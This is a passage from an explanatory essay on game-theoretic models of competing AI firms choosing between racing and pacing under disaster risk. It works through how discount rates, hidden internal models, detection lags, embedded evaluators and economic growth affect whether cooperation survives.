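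This result depends on the hazard being constant. If the hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, racing is fairly safe at first and dangerous later, and an impatient firm gives less weight to the dangerous years. For this case, Fudenberg and Koh define an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is with the changing one. They prove that this effective hazard falls as r rises.

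In the example of theirs mentioned above, the yearly hazard rises by 3.2 percentage points for each year of racing, if one takes their unit of time to be a decade. The effective hazard at different discount rates is then:

| Discount rate r | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.6% | only pacing |
| 30% | 9.0% | racing and pacing |
| 60% | 5.3% | racing and pacing |
| 70% | 4.7% | only racing |

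Racing becomes an equilibrium once the discount rate reaches about 25%, and pacing stops being one at about 65%. The technology and the market are the same in every row.

Even with a constant hazard, impatient firms accept only short pauses. Suppose both firms are already above the threshold and can either give up on safety and race, or wait for safety to catch up while their profits stay level and the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 8%, the model's formulas imply that the firms would wait up to 2.3 years at a discount rate of 15%, one year at 30% and less than six months at 60%. Impatient firms can therefore break an agreement that starts late, even if they would have kept the same agreement had it started in time.

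Firms may also react to each other's past behaviour, as in the repeated games of the folk theorem. That adds a case in which impatience rules out cooperation altogether. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and

r + h > (α² + β²)/(α − β),

every equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold is an endless race, whatever the firms threaten or promise. In the example, the right-hand side is 50%. At lower discount rates the model leaves open whether firms could agree on something else.

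The "something else" need not be safe, so very patient rivals are not necessarily careful. If the hazard is constant in the middle region and r + h is smaller than α, the firms can cooperate by taking turns, with one developing at full speed while the other waits. Each tolerates its rival's turn because its own will be worth enough later. With a hazard of 8%, this works at discount rates between 10% and 12%. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

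### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the model so far, each firm immediately sees how fast the other is moving. In practice, companies train and use AI models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new AI model stays hidden from the rival for a fixed time L, during which it earns nothing and endangers nobody.

A firm that secretly starts racing is found out after L years. Its rival then races too, but both now move at the same speed, so the rival never closes the gap. Counting from the release of its first secretly developed model, the cheating firm's profits grow at α − vβ for L years, while the rival is still pacing, and at α − β afterwards. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

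(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r − α + vβ + h and b = r − α + β + h. Setting this equal to the value of pacing and solving for L gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive in the middle region:

L* = ln(1/x)/a, where x = [b/(r − v(α − β))] · [(1 − v)α − h]/[(1 − v)β].

This has the same form as the simple lag formula for cartels and treaties. The rate a is the discount rate plus the hazard, minus the growth rate of the cheat's profits, and x corresponds to the critical discount factor. In the example, with a hazard of 8%, x falls only from 0.52 to 0.42 as the discount rate r rises from 15% to 60%, so the discount rate matters mainly through its effect on a.

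Fudenberg and Koh often use α = 2 and β = 1, which are the same numbers as in the example if time is measured in decades. With v = 0.5 and h = 0.8, L* is 0.35 at r = 3 and 0.16 at r = 6. In years, with other hazards added:

| Disaster hazard | r = 15% | r = 30% | r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 8% | 8.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 9% | 14.1 | 6.1 | 2.9 |

Impatience shortens the tolerable lag in every row, although the firms stay in the same region at every value of r. Doubling the discount rate from 30% to 60% cuts the lag by a little more than half. Once again, the decision to cheat depends on timing, because the cheat enjoys its lead first and faces a racing rival later.

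The hazard of disaster has a larger effect than the discount rate, and it works in the opposite direction from a termination hazard. A termination hazard applies whether or not the parties keep their agreement, but the disaster can happen only if someone races, so a more dangerous technology makes rivals tolerate longer lags. Pacing survives any lag once the hazard reaches the upper cutoff of 10%, but none at 5%. If companies kept their models internal for six months, pacing would fail in only one cell of the table, where the danger is modest and the discount rate is 60%.

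These figures depend on the assumption that hidden models are harmless. That is doubtful, since the evaluation organisation METR published a report in May 2026 on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If internal models were dangerous from the start, a secret racer would face the risk before earning anything from them, and would gain less from cheating than the table shows.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Amodei also called for embedded evaluators in his essay. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). In the model, such evaluators help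 by shortening the lag, L, but only if the rival learns what they find. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board, or publishes a summary a year later, would barely change the lag.

### Who stops first?

*Racing to Ruin* instead studies when two firms choose to stop developing AI. Each develops at a fixed speed until it stops, after which it cannot start again. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm then keeps earning profits from what it has built.

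If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development has a limit even in the worst equilibrium. Neither firm continues past the point where the extra profit growth from developing while its rival stands still no longer exceeds the hazard. As with the cutoffs above, the discount rate does not affect this limit, because one more month of development raises all future profits by some percentage and adds some percentage chance of losing them all.

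Delay brings the discount rate back. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. The firm that stops first has a bad time of it until then, because its rival keeps taking customers and the danger continues. Its reward comes later, when the rival notices, stops as well, and both can enjoy safe profits for ever. With the same profit function as before and a constant hazard above α, racing for ever is an equilibrium whenever the average lag is longer than

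(h − α + β)/(αr).

Doubling the discount rate halves this limit. With α = 20%, β = 10% and a hazard of 25%, it is 5 years at r = 15%, 2.5 years at 30% and 15 months at 60%. (The hazard has to be this high because the model covers firms that want to stop as soon as they know the other has.)

When news travels faster than that, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium. Each firm would rather stop second, so both hold out, on average for about as long as news takes to arrive.

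A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. In an extension of the model, each firm thinks there is some chance that the other will race whatever it learns. For any stop to occur, each firm must be confident enough that its rival is not like this. The extension's formulas, applied to the same numbers with an average lag of one year, put the minimum confidence at 43% for a discount rate of 15%, 63% for 30% and 85% for 60%. Below these levels, both firms race until disaster strikes. Impatient firms therefore need more trust in their rivals as well as better information about them.

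Faster information about whether a rival has stopped can also undermine cooperation, though. It helps a firm that stops first, because its rival responds sooner. But if two firms have agreed to stop on the same day, each loses less by continuing a little longer until it has proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of trust, speeding up detection can first destroy an agreed joint stop, and make it worthwhile to stop first only once detection is fast enough. Embedded evaluators could also undermine a joint stop if their reports came quickly enough that firms would lose little by waiting, but too slowly to make stopping first safe.

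### A race with only one decision

Patience can hold an agreement together only if firms can respond to each other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analyse a race in which firms choose their strategies only once, so they cannot respond. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

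Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, much as both players defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

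The paper considers mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor as remedies. These come from outside the relationship or change who takes part in it, and they can improve welfare in some circumstances. If AI development turned out to be a single race to one decisive breakthrough, the paper would be a better guide than *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whose tolerable lags would then mean little.

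A weakness of the other two models is that each has only two firms, while at least three American companies and several Chinese ones are developing leading AI systems. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also holds with more firms as long as every firm sees immediately when another stops, but they do not claim this when progress is hidden. Adding members weakens a cartel, and in a race a single firm that refuses to stop can also keep all the others in danger.

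### Putting growth into the models

None of these papers derives the discount rate from expected growth. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the discount rate r is a given number, and firms maximise the present value of their profits. r can naturally be read as the firm's cost of capital. By Fisher separation, a boom would then raise r only if investors and lenders expected the boom.

Suppose an AI company's cost of capital is 15%. The Ramsey rule with ρ = 1%, θ = 1.5 and 2% growth accounts for 4 points, and a risk premium makes up the other 11. If everyone became certain of 30% growth and the premium stayed the same, the cost of capital would rise to 57%. With the numbers used so far, the models give:

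| | r = 15% | r = 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs for a constant hazard | 5% and 10% | 5% and 10% |
| Longest hidden lag, hazard of 8% | 8.2 years | 1.7 years |
| Effective hazard when danger rises with distance | 12.6% (only pacing) | 5.6% (racing and pacing) |
| Longest average lag before an endless race becomes possible, hazard of 25% | 5 years | 1.3 years |

If explosive growth were certain, pacing would therefore be more fragile but still possible. Firms that could see each other's progress within a few months would still be within both lag limits, as long as the hazard was not close to the lower cutoff.

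The longest hidden lag falls less if the market for AI grows with the economy regardless of what the firms do. That growth is subtracted from the discount rate, as the growth of the stakes γ is in the effective discount rate k. If it added 28 percentage points to profit growth, the net rate would rise from 15% to 29%, and the longest hidden lag would be 3.6 years. At θ = 1, the lag would not change.

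A boom could also undermine pacing by raising profits. If the boom came from AI, each step in capability would presumably earn more than before, which means a higher α. Doubling both α and β in the example moves the cutoffs to 10% and 20%, so a hazard of 8% is too low for pacing to be an equilibrium at any discount rate or lag. Changes in r matter only to firms that would like to pace together, whereas an increase in α − β can stop them from wanting to. If AI causes explosive growth, this effect is probably a greater concern than discounting.

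The Ramsey rule also works against racing if the race itself causes the boom. Suppose the owners' consumption would grow faster by some amount d each year if the firms raced than if they paced. The owners would then discount the profits from racing at a rate higher by θd, and pacing would be worth more whenever

h + θd ≥ (1 − v)(α − β).

With θ = 1.5 and two extra points of growth, a hazard of 2% would make pacing the better outcome, compared with 5% in the original model. Here the prospect of getting richer helps cooperation, because it makes the extra profits from racing less valuable. This effect depends on owners sharing in the general boom, as holders of a broad share portfolio would. For founders who live on their own company's profits, the potential gain from racing depends on whether their utility has a ceiling, as in Jones's model of extinction risk.

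Two other assumptions limit how well these numbers apply to 2026. First, firms in these models lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also cared about losses to the rest of society, and the same should be true if executives feared for their own lives. Second, both models require r to be larger than α − β, so that profits do not grow faster than the discount rate forever. In the example, profits grow by 10% a year in a race. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown at about fifteen times that rate, and while such growth lasts, firms have much more to gain from staying ahead than in the example.
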